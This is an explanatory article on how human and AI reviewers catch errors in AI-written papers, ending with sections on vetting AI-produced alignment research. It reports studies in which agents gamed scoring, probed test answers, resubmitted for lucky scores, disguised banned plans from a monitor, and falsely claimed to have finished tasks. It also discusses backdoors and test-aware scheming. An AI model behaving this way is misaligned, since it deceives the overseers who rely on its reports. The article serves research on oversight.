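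Invented references also get into papers that people submit as their own. The Decoder reported that more than 100 fake citations had passed review at NeurIPS 2025. The company GPTZero found them by running its software on the accepted papers.

Reviewers understandably missed the made-up references. Looking up 37 references at one minute each would take more than half an hour, a large part of the roughly two hours that the BMJ's reviewers spent on a paper. Until recently, the search would nearly always have been a waste of time, because human authors seldom make up sources, though they often misquote them.

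Software can search for cited titles far more easily than a referee can, but finding a title doesn't show whether the source supports the claim that cites it. An invented reference may be only a minor error in itself. It matters more as a sign that nobody checked that part of the text.

### Flaws hidden from the reader

The first independent tests of The AI Scientist examined its experiments as well as its papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Beel, Kan and Baumgart of the original 2024 version. Five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. It wrote papers on the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. It also presented established techniques as new.

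With only seven papers, the true share with wrong numbers could be anywhere from 18% to 90%, and the figure is weak evidence about systems built on current models. But a referee may be unable to spot wrong numbers without seeing the experiment's output, because they can be consistent with everything else in the paper, as invented patient data can.

More recent systems can also describe their own work wrongly. In the audit of ScientistTwo's 50 papers, 11 described a method that did not match the code, and in one project the code broke the rules of the task. The developers then had one agent compare each paper with its code and another correct the text. They discarded the project that broke the rules, and the other 49 passed the audit. These corrections make a paper describe the system's work accurately, but the method may still be bad.

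Luo and colleagues tested how AI research systems behave when nobody checks each step. They invented a task in which a system must predict whether a hidden rule accepts a sequence of coloured shapes, and gave it to Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported a score above 97% in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, rather than looking at the test answers, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

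Both systems also tended to choose what to report by its test score, a flaw called post-hoc selection bias. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project and let it choose which to report. Normally, the version that did best on the training and validation data also did best on the test data, and The AI Scientist never picked the worst version. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the version that did worst on the training and validation data had the best test score, it picked that version 49% of the time.

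They then tested whether an auditor could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and planted it where it did not occur often enough naturally. The auditor was a language model, not a person. It judged each project first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, from an early version of the study:

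| Flaw | Paper alone: detected | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: detected | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measure of performance | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Result selected by its test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

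When the auditing model saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so its judgements were of little use. In the version published in October 2026, it was right 53.7% of the time from the paper alone and 81.5% of the time with the full record. Combined with the other scores in the article, these figures imply that the full record raised the detection rate from about 34% to 79% and lowered the false alarm rate from about 26% to 16%.

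The auditor had an easier job than a journal would, because it was checking for a flaw specified in advance, which half of the projects had. If only one project in ten had the flaw, about two thirds of the auditor's flags would be false alarms, even with the full record. Luo and colleagues also edited the logs to match the flaws they planted, but a real system might leave no trace of what it did.

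The experiment doesn't show how well people would do with the same records. But a human referee who gets only the paper is missing the same information the model was missing. The referee might ask for the data if a score looked implausibly high.

### How these errors compare with human ones

Most kinds of errors in AI-written papers also occur in papers by people. Luo and colleagues note that human scientists also leak test data and report only their best results. Statcheck and the mass reproduction in economics and political science showed that inconsistent p-values and coding errors are common in human papers too. None of the studies of AI-written papers counted confirmed errors in comparable human papers, so they can't show whether AI-written or human papers have more errors.

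Invented references and results seem to be more typical of AI than of human researchers. A researcher who makes up an experiment usually knows it and risks their career. A language model can describe an experiment that never happened as confidently as a real one, without any intention to deceive. A referee who assumes that the authors ran the experiments they describe will therefore be wrong more often with papers written by AI.

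Human reviewers of AI-written papers also complain about weak ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes attempts to automate research with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists gaps in the model's field knowledge and scientific taste among the problems. An unoriginal paper can still be correct, but a reviewer who rejects it as dull has little reason to check its numbers.

Many of the early papers were badly written or had duplicated figures, which gave reviewers another reason to be suspicious. Reviewers will lose these clues as presentation improves, and it is unclear whether hidden flaws will become rarer at the same pace.

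### The backlog at Purdue

In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira described the Purdue University experiment that left them with months of reviewing. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of the earliest.

Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 possible papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The drafts and other write-ups came to 1,699 pages. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

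Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing all of this would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days for each of the 53 items, which they think is probably too few for a careful check. At the postdoctoral salary of about $28 an hour that Wessel mentioned, 160 eight-hour days would cost about $36,000. The researchers paid $800 a month for their subscriptions to the models, and the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at normal rates.

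The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. This is encouraging, but they do not say how much they checked, so we cannot calculate an error rate. If they had thoroughly checked five of the 45 possible papers and found nothing, the share with major errors could still be as high as 45%. Some of the results have proofs in Lean, but they had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

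The agents found every error the researchers know of, including some major ones, before any person looked at the work. In one project, they wrote software to calculate limits on how good the solution to an optimisation problem can be, with a certificate for each limit that a separate program could check. They reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later audited the work and discovered that the checking program had been accepting steps it should have rejected. When the agents repaired the program and rechecked the certificates, only 188 of the 269 passed, though none of the rejected limits turned out to be false. New runs brought the total to 203.

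Every result was supposed to pass a review by an agent that had not worked on it, so the 81 invalid certificates had presumably passed at least one review. A person who trusted that first review would have accepted them all.

Other developers have the same problem on a smaller scale. ScientistTwo produced 86 papers at an average cost of $3,765. AI reviewers scored all 86, and human reviewers read 33 of them.

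## AI reviewers compared with human ones, and the two together

An AI reviewer can read a paper in minutes, often for less than a dollar, so journals and conferences could use one on every submission. Whether that would make up for the weaknesses of human checking depends on how many errors the AI finds that people would have missed.

### Reviews rated side by side

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The 134 human reviews covered 124 papers and came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its authors submit it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions the experts had received and once with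 a custom prompt and web search.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, to compare human and AI reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it regardless of which review came first. The AI reviews came out ahead on every measure. They also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

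Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. With only ten pairs, the true share could easily be as low as two thirds. AI judges may prefer AI reviews for their prose, but the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length.

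Nobody knew how many errors the 124 papers contained, so the study gives no detection rate for either the AI or the human reviewers. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so that ranking could not account for serious flaws that both reviews missed. When later given the full manuscripts, GPT-5.5 still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, but it could mark a review down for missing a flaw only if it detected the flaw itself. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

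Other comparisons from 2026 are less one-sided. Dolan mentions a comparison covering 119 manuscripts at BMJ Open, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms one by one. The criticisms were of 82 papers, most of them from Nature Communications. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated how much it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

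On a measure that combined these ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated humans. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, unlike in King and Worthington's study, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing the methods of a subfield, losing track of long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor problems.

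These percentages favour short reviews. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, and AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. If the scores are shares of criticisms that passed all three tests, a typical GPT-5.2 review had about 2.5 good criticisms. A human review of average length would have had about four, if its criticisms were as good as the top-rated reviewers'. When the team compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's web page, CMU Paper Reviewer.

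Three public AI reviewing tools differ in the same way. Kim and colleagues scored them with an automated version of the scientists' criteria. Their own tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper, and 95.5% of them were good. OpenAIReview made 18.6, and only 57.6% were good, but that is still about 11 good criticisms per paper, more than twice as many as their tool made. An author with time to sort through the list might prefer OpenAIReview, but a busy editor probably would not.

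*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, at the AAAI conference. The researchers added one AI review, labelled as such, to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review. They produced the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. They asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on nine criteria, from −2 to 2.

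AI reviews scored higher on six of the nine measures. The biggest gap, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and gave more unhelpful suggestions.

The respondents knew which reviews were AI-written, and only some of the people invited chose to answer. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about any review of their own work, this imbalance alone would make the human reviews look worse. Like the editors in King and Worthington's study, the respondents gave opinions about the reviews and did not check them against a list of known errors.

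### The BMJ's flawed papers again

Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues gave 15 language models the papers from the BMJ training trial, in which 607 human reviewers had already looked for planted errors. The models found 53% to 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the humans, according to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026). The BMJ reviewers found 29% to 33% of the major errors on average, so the 27% may include minor ones. The models took an average of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper, while the BMJ's reviewers took about two hours.

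The models could have seen the BMJ papers, or the published list of errors in them, during training, so Rust's team also planted the same 14 types of error in trial reports from 2026 (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, on the Russian science site N+1). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found up to 99% of the errors in the newer reports, so memory is unlikely to explain its high score on the BMJ papers.

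This is the best evidence that current models catch more errors than ordinary referees, because both reviewed the same papers. But two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the AI reviews against a fixed answer key, and their marking may have been more generous than that of the people who marked the human reviews twenty years earlier. Some human reviewers may also have stopped listing errors early, as Greenhalgh did, but that can explain only part of the gap.

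The result also concerns reports of randomised trials, which suit AI reviewers because researchers have written detailed guidelines on what can go wrong in a trial, and a model can check a report against all of them. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted inconsistencies between papers' results, interpretation and claims, and found no significant effect on the AI reviews. The best models of late 2026 might do better, but checking whether a conclusion follows from the results is a different skill from recognising biased randomisation.

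### Planted errors without human reviewers

Most recent tests with planted errors involve only AI reviewers.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 30% | 71% |
| Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* | 200 from leading journals | One per paper | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | Under 3% | 70.6% |
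| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | Under 3% | 81.1% |

How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the system. The two worst systems in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues were small models trained on conference reviews. They may have learned to write like referees without learning to find errors. Large models also differed. When asked in one sentence to referee an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% and GPT-5.5's only to 61.3%.

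Tools helped where a model couldn't get the answer from the paper alone. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find in that field. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia's team that has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of these misquotations, and no other system found more than 27%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false positives.

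In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found the most errors, and all 11 systems together found 93 of the 100. The seven that they all missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements, which is plausible, but human referees also tend to overlook omissions.

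Hamroun first had four models review the published versions of 200 articles from 2026, in journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, with rates that ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Hamroun then planted a single methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and even the best model missed about 40% of these flaws.

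Hamroun treats the harsh verdicts as a sign that the models can't recognise sound work. The verdicts are weak evidence of that, since published papers contain plenty of real errors and human referees at such journals often ask for major revisions too. But a model that recommends major revision for every paper doesn't help an editor tell papers apart, even if its individual comments are good.

AI models are quickly getting better at detecting errors, at least those of known types. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used a written classification of errors to test models on economics papers that evaluate policies. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July one model found 99% of the errors in papers with a single error, but models found a smaller share when a paper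 had several.

The tests by Litvak, Hamroun, and Zubeldia and colleagues included no human reviewers, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with those in the BMJ trial. Some of the planted errors, such as a wrong second decimal, were too slight for most referees to bother reporting. The AI reviewers also wrote much more than human referees do. GPT-5.5 made 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, and a human referee who made that many would probably catch more errors too. Rust's study is better evidence that the strongest models outperform a typical referee, while the tests without human reviewers are more useful for showing what AI reviewers miss.

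### Panels of AI reviewers

Running several AI reviewers catches more errors than running one, but not as many as it would if they missed errors independently. With independent misses, the pooling formula puts the chance that all 11 of Litvak's systems would miss a given error at about one in 6,500, so together they should have found all 100, but they missed seven. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Combining different models helped more. The best one found 71 errors, and the general-purpose models together found 91.

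Kim and colleagues measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same criticisms. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two humans. They conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably offer less diverse views than a human panel.

Part of this gap may come from the length of the reviews. By another measure, a human reviewer made 25.8% of the criticisms that a colleague had made, so the 3.1% must measure something else. If it is the share of matches among all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each review, then two people who each make nine criticisms and have two in common would match on 2 of 81 pairs, or 2.5%, while two models that each make four and have two in common would match on 2 of 16, or 12.5%.

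Low overlap can also mean that each reviewer missed a lot. If a paper has many faults and each reviewer finds only a few of them, two reviewers will seldom name the same one. This may partly explain why the human reviewers overlapped so little.

AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared up to eight models with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. The eight models also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

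Adding more models of the same sort would help little. If reviewers' errors correlate at *r*, the average of *n* scores is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent scores. With *r* = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3.

Letting the models discuss a paper did not remove the errors they shared. In Mueller's test, they changed their judgments together, both after the authors' reply and during discussion. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both made the models judge independently and improved the panel's scores.

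*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also reports that AI reviewers of papers for the ICLR conference agree with each other too much, and warns that authors can manipulate such reviewers into giving higher scores.

### People and AI working together

Human and AI reviewers seem to miss different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms that a human reviewer raised, about as many as a second human did, and roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer made. Mueller also found that human reviewers raised many weaknesses that eight models missed. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, or one human to an AI panel, should therefore help more than adding another reviewer of the same kind.

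Committee members at AAAI had a similar impression. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Perhaps most of its additional points were minor, or reviewers who had already made up their minds gave it little weight.

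These results concern lists of comments that people and models wrote separately. When people use AI while they work, they may find fewer errors than people and AI would find separately. The Institute for Replication tested this in its contest, which Brodeur and colleagues described in 2025. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the analysis. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some were AI-led, meaning that people gave a model only minimal guidance.

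The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, while the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the human-only teams. The human-only teams found on average 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

The result for AI-led teams is out of date because they used models from 2024 or earlier, while today's agents can work through a paper's data and code for hours by themselves. It is harder to say whether the result for AI-assisted teams still holds. Better models would help if those teams lost time correcting the model's mistakes, but could make the problem worse if automation bias made the teams look less carefully.

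The contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT may also have relied on it too much, since they seldom added comments of their own. Reviewers might avoid this by writing down their own criticisms before they see the AI's. That would keep the two lists independent, although none of these studies tested whether it helps people find more errors.

Someone also has to decide which of the AI's comments are right. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues averaged nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking GPT-5.5's 51 comments on one of Litvak's papers would take about eight hours, four times as long as the BMJ's reviewers spent on a whole review. Checking the comments of all 11 systems, about 364 per paper, would take 58 hours, though many would be duplicates.

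Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable for reviewers to save time safely by checking only the comments that a model was unsure about.

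## Vetting safety research produced by AI

Some AI developers plan to have AI systems do most of the research on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). People would build an AI system to do this research and spend their own time checking its work. Leike later moved to Anthropic and wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude was already writing almost all of the research code.

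Having AI produce alignment research saves time only if people can check the research faster than they could do it themselves, and it is safe only if they catch the errors that matter.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike argues that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without playing well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, two committees reviewing the same papers made the same decision on 77% of them.

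The 77% agreement rate is weaker support than it looks, because committees that decided at random would have agreed about 65% of the time. Leike also argues, more generally, that if checking alignment research were as hard as doing it, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else.

Leike accepts that deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a checker who doesn't know this would pass the code.

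In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a mathematical counterexample to the idea that checking something is always easier than producing it. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, because they can choose a simple one. But a checker may be given any program, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

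Some commenters replied that a checker can send back any program that isn't obviously fine. Others said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The reply was that delegation needs only a reasonable chance of catching each problem, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

Experiments on reviewers support parts of both positions. The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper and missed most of its major errors, while scientists judged someone else's criticism in under ten minutes. People are evidently much better at confirming a flaw than at establishing that a paper has none, but anyone who relies on a safety result needs to know that it has no serious flaw.

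Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the customer's ignorance. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that people who don't understand a problem can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so they don't know when to ask for a better one. But the COBPeer novices showed that a checker can manage with little expertise if an expert has specified what to compare, although this helps only with errors the expert anticipated.

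A paper may also lack the information needed to tell whether its result is right, as Wentworth notes in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. One example is the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. Wentworth thinks handing alignment research to AI has a real chance of working, but doesn't expect it to.

Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people can judge the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. They can study how an AI system behaves on tasks where they can check its answers, and use that to predict how it will behave where they can't. They can also try to examine its internal workings. Most real evaluation considers both the research and how it was produced, as when an editor weighs a manuscript and its author's record.

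Carlsmith expects how hard research is to vet to depend on its kind. Work that aims to raise a score is the easiest to judge, followed by ordinary experimental science and mathematics. Conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it, is the hardest. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. But that record depends heavily on later experiments. In the SCORE project, about half of the papers that had passed review failed to replicate.

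### An automated study from 2026

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a problem where success is easy to score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this, researchers use a small, weak model to teach a stronger one and measure how much of the strong model's ability they can bring out. The score is

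(result with the method − weak model's result) / (result of training on correct answers − weak model's result).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, a strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%, and a strong model trained with the new method gets 75%, the method scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

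The researchers then had to check whether the agents had earned their scores. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task that involved predicting whether programs were correct, an agent ran the programs instead. Agents also worked out the answers to some test questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score rose.

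None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Testing on questions from a different source did not always expose the cheating, because some shortcuts worked on those too, so someone had to look at the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries, but nobody knows what share of such entries it missed.

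Even without cheating, the 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit repeatedly and keep whatever scored best on the test data. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse.

When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but its score in the technical report is 0.78, well below the best score. Readers have to compare the two documents to notice the discrepancy.

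Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. This supports Leike's position, at least for a task with a numerical score and methods that people can follow. Wen and colleagues expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are harder to verify.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a larger study from August, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to produce 1,601 methods for reducing misbehaviour such as deception. Reviewing them all at the BMJ reviewers' pace of about 110 minutes each would have taken more than 2,900 hours, so the researchers automated most of the checking. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and could not revise it afterwards. One AI monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the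 code, and another checked that the paper matched the code.

After the runs, a monitor reviewed the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 examined the suspicious ones, confirming cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved methods.

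The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the true rate depends on how much the monitor missed. If it caught 70% of cases, there were about 56 in total, and if it caught 30%, there were 130. The same model did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have overlooked some of the same things in both roles. The researchers also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

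### Why errors might go unnoticed

Both studies used problems with a measurable outcome. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ask what would happen if AI agents took over the rest of alignment research. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI helps people produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates how likely the new model is to be free of scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI doing the research isn't scheming.

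Their argument starts with hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty on test questions. They must then judge how much those results reveal about its behaviour in real use, and combine many such judgements into one estimate.

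Plenty of evidence shows that people miss errors even when the right answer is clear, but none of the experiments on reviewers tested how well people judge whether a safety test predicts a model's real behaviour. The closest evidence is that most referees who reviewed the invented migraine trial failed to notice that its conclusion was unsupported.

Bowkis and colleagues then argue that training will make the remaining errors harder to find. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which teaches them to avoid only the errors that raters notice. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an earlier paper led by Wen. After training with a reward meant to reflect human approval, models were no better at answering questions about a text or writing programs, but people who had a few minutes to check the models' work accepted more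 of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

That result is now in doubt. In 2025 other researchers examined the code and reported serious bugs in the training. They corrected one of the experiments and did not find the effect. The concern remains reasonable, since rewarding a model for approval also rewards it for looking right.

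More recent models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. But the companies caught these cases, so the figures don't show that people miss them. The claim that training on approval hides errors in *research* is still supported mainly by argument.

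AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In a hypothetical example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested sees the name and behaves well. Invented references are an example that has occurred in practice. But most known errors in AI-written papers also occur in human-written ones. None of the studies of AI-written papers tested whether people miss AI errors more often than equally serious human errors.

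In the extreme case, an AI system might rely on an argument that no human can follow. This is still speculative in alignment research. Wen and colleagues called some of their agents' ideas alien but could understand them.

The argument about correlated evidence has better support. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Someone who overlooks the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

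The comparison of eight models with human reviewers showed that AI reviewers make correlated errors. AI agents doing research also tend to choose similar approaches. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) trained the model on its own better answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used one family of training methods. In the earlier study, agents quickly settled on a few ideas unless the researchers gave each a different starting point. Using similar methods makes shared errors more likely, though not certain.

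Alignment researchers may not be able to learn safely from failure. Physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first clear sign could be the harm done by a model already in use.

Researchers do get useful feedback from current models. The production test by Wen and colleagues showed that a promising method did little, without harming the public. Leike reports that after Anthropic found models acting against their users in simulated workplaces, fairly simple training brought the rate close to zero. The argument is about later models that could do serious harm the first time they fail, or that behave well only when tested. Past research can't establish how likely that is, but it does show that errors can last a long time, as when Voevodsky believed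 a false theorem for 22 years.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks well from the start. One approach is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but confirming that it did requires judging the harder task. Another is to break a hard question into easier ones, but some of these will still need difficult judgements, and someone has to combine the answers without treating them as independent. Leike reports little progress on hard-to-supervise tasks, despite much effort in 2025.

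### A thousand papers

Suppose AI agents write 1,000 safety papers, and 100 of them are seriously flawed. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the flawed papers, about the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers caught major errors, and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. They pass 70 flawed papers and 810 sound ones, so review lowers the share of flawed papers from 10% to 8.0%. They also reject three sound papers for every flawed one. At 110 minutes per paper, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 1,830 hours, roughly a year of work for one person.

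| | 30% detection | 70% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers that pass | 70 | 30 |
| Sound papers that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Share of passed papers that are flawed | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Chance that 20 passed papers include a flawed one | 81% | 52% |
| Chance that a flawed paper or a flawed replacement passes within three tries | 97% | 66% |
| Share of passed papers that are flawed after up to three tries | 9.8% | 6.8% |

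An overall safety assessment draws on many papers, so even a small share of flawed ones matters. Even if vetting catches 70% of flawed papers, an assessment that relies on 20 papers picked at random from those that passed will probably include at least one flawed paper. Whether that changes the conclusion depends on how much the assessment relies on that paper.

The last two rows of the table show what happens when agents respond to a rejection by submitting another paper. If an agent replaces each rejected flawed paper with another flawed one, for up to three tries, and reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each, they catch all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). When sound papers also get three tries, 9.8% of the papers that pass are flawed, so the review achieves almost nothing. An AI system can write a replacement in hours, while a human author might take months.

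This kind of selection happens whenever someone keeps generating papers until one passes, even if the model hasn't learned to mislead people. Reviewers can reduce the problem by recording every attempt and requiring the agents to fix any flaw the reviewers find.

### Replies to the pessimistic case

Reviewers of safety research could do much better than a journal's referees, because they may be specialists with access to the code and logs. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full record, it caught far more flaws than when it had only the paper. But thorough audits take a long time. ERROR's basic fee would buy 40 hours per paper, and at that rate auditing all 1,000 papers would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 working years.

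Auditing only the 20 papers behind an important decision would take 800 hours, less than half the time needed to skim the whole collection at the BMJ reviewers' pace. This seems a much better use of specialists' time. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, someone has to choose the papers. If an AI system does that, people have to trust its judgement about which evidence matters.

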